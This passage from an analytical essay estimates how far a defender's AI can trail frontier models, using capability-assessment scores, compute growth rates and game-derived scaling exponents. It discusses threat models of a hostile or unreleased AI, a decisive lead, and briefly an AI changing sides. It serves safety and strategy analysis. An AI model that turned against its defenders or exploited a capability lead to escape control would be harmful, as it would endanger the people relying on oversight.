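A short lag can also mean a large difference in what a model can do. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit a browser component. The best commercial models did so in about 20 of the 41. A defender who had to find those weaknesses first would have been much worse off with a model three months behind.

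A lag in months doesn't convert neatly to a lag in points either. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which corresponded to 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so a model can be many points behind a leader that has only just moved ahead.

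CAISI reports its results on a scale that looks like Elo, but the models were solving tasks rather than playing each other, so the formula for expected scores would not give a win rate between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and the leading model, GPT-5.5, had 1260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

How much that matters for defenders depends on how hard the task is. On a task where the weaker model would succeed 50% of the time, the stronger one would succeed 93% of the time. On a much easier task, the weaker model would succeed 98.6% of the time and the stronger one 99.9%. The defenders' AI could therefore lag far behind and still do the defensive jobs that today's models already do easily.

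The second-placed developers are closer to the frontier than the open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, and Google had 166. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, Google was about two and a half months behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic reached 174 in November. By this measure, Kokotajlo's condition that several US companies be within three months of the frontier was met in October, though nobody knows whether it would be met during an intelligence explosion.

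None of these comparisons can include unreleased models. Raschka notes that a company may have reached a given score privately before its public model did. Release dates reveal only part of that delay. Google, for instance, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, but the model must have existed for some time before either date.

If the hostile system is an unreleased model, the gap between its developer's internal and released models adds to the defenders' lag. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one. Defenders three months behind the public model would then be six months behind the hostile one. Kokotajlo could accept a three-month lag but fears a six-month one, and the public figures would show only three months.

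### When a fixed lag becomes a larger lead

A six-month lag doesn't always mean the same difference in power. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Vitalik explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. But if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead turns into a larger and larger ratio.

With computing power as the measure of strength, the leader's advantage is

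ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If computing power doubles every nine months, a leader six months ahead has 1.6 times as much as the follower. That ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time and the lag do. If the doubling time falls to three months, the leader has four times as much, and if it falls to one month, 64 times as much. The lag could also grow if the leader used its better AI to do research faster than anyone else.

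Vitalik's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies the value of existing computers by a hundred. Whoever found it could immediately use it to look for the next improvement, before anyone else had caught up. In his 2025 essay, he concludes that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, so spreading the technology becomes important for safety.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger of a decisive lead just as seriously, and compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they propose a different answer, which is that countries that feared falling behind could sabotage the leading project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, before it reached superintelligence. A defender relying on this wouldn't need AI almost as good as the leader's, but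 would have to notice the project and act while its lead was still small.

### Turning three and six months into an expected score

The scaling exponents from board games, described earlier, make it possible to work out what today's rate of growth would mean if a conflict were a game. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute behind the best AI systems grew at that rate, the leader's advantage would be

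- 2.5^(3/12) = 1.26 times the compute for a lag of three months
- 2.5^(6/12) = 1.58 times the compute for a lag of six months.

The formula given earlier, 1 / (1 + ratio^α), then gives the defenders' expected score.

| Source of the exponent | α | Defenders' score, 3 months behind | Defenders' score, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oware | 0.37 | 48% | 46% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 47% | 44% |
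| Random-number model | 1 | 44% | 39% |
| Hex | 1.3 | 43% | 36% |

These numbers seem to support Davidson. If the defenders' AI were six months behind instead of three, they would score between 2 and 7 fewer points in 100 games. Even in Hex, they would score about as well as a chess engine rated 100 Elo below its opponent.

The same lag would hurt the defenders more if AI improved faster. With a doubling time of three months, defenders six months behind would score 32% in Connect Four and 14% in Hex. With a doubling time of one month, they would score 9% and 0.4%. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson may therefore be about how quickly AI improves at the critical time, since Kokotajlo is imagining an intelligence explosion.

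This calculation is not a forecast. The growth rate covers chips added around the world for every purpose, and a developer six months behind may have more chips than the leader. The exponents come from games with fixed rules and equal forces, and no one has measured an exponent for a conflict. The scores also apply to a single contest, and an expected score of 44% is little help in judging whether the defenders would survive ten attacks or what would happen if an AI changed sides.

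The calculation also leaves out better training methods, which CAISI's results suggest could matter a lot. Even with the exponent from Hex, an eight-month lag would mean a gap of only about 138 points. On CAISI's scale, where points measure the odds of solving a task, the model eight months behind trailed the leader by 460 points.
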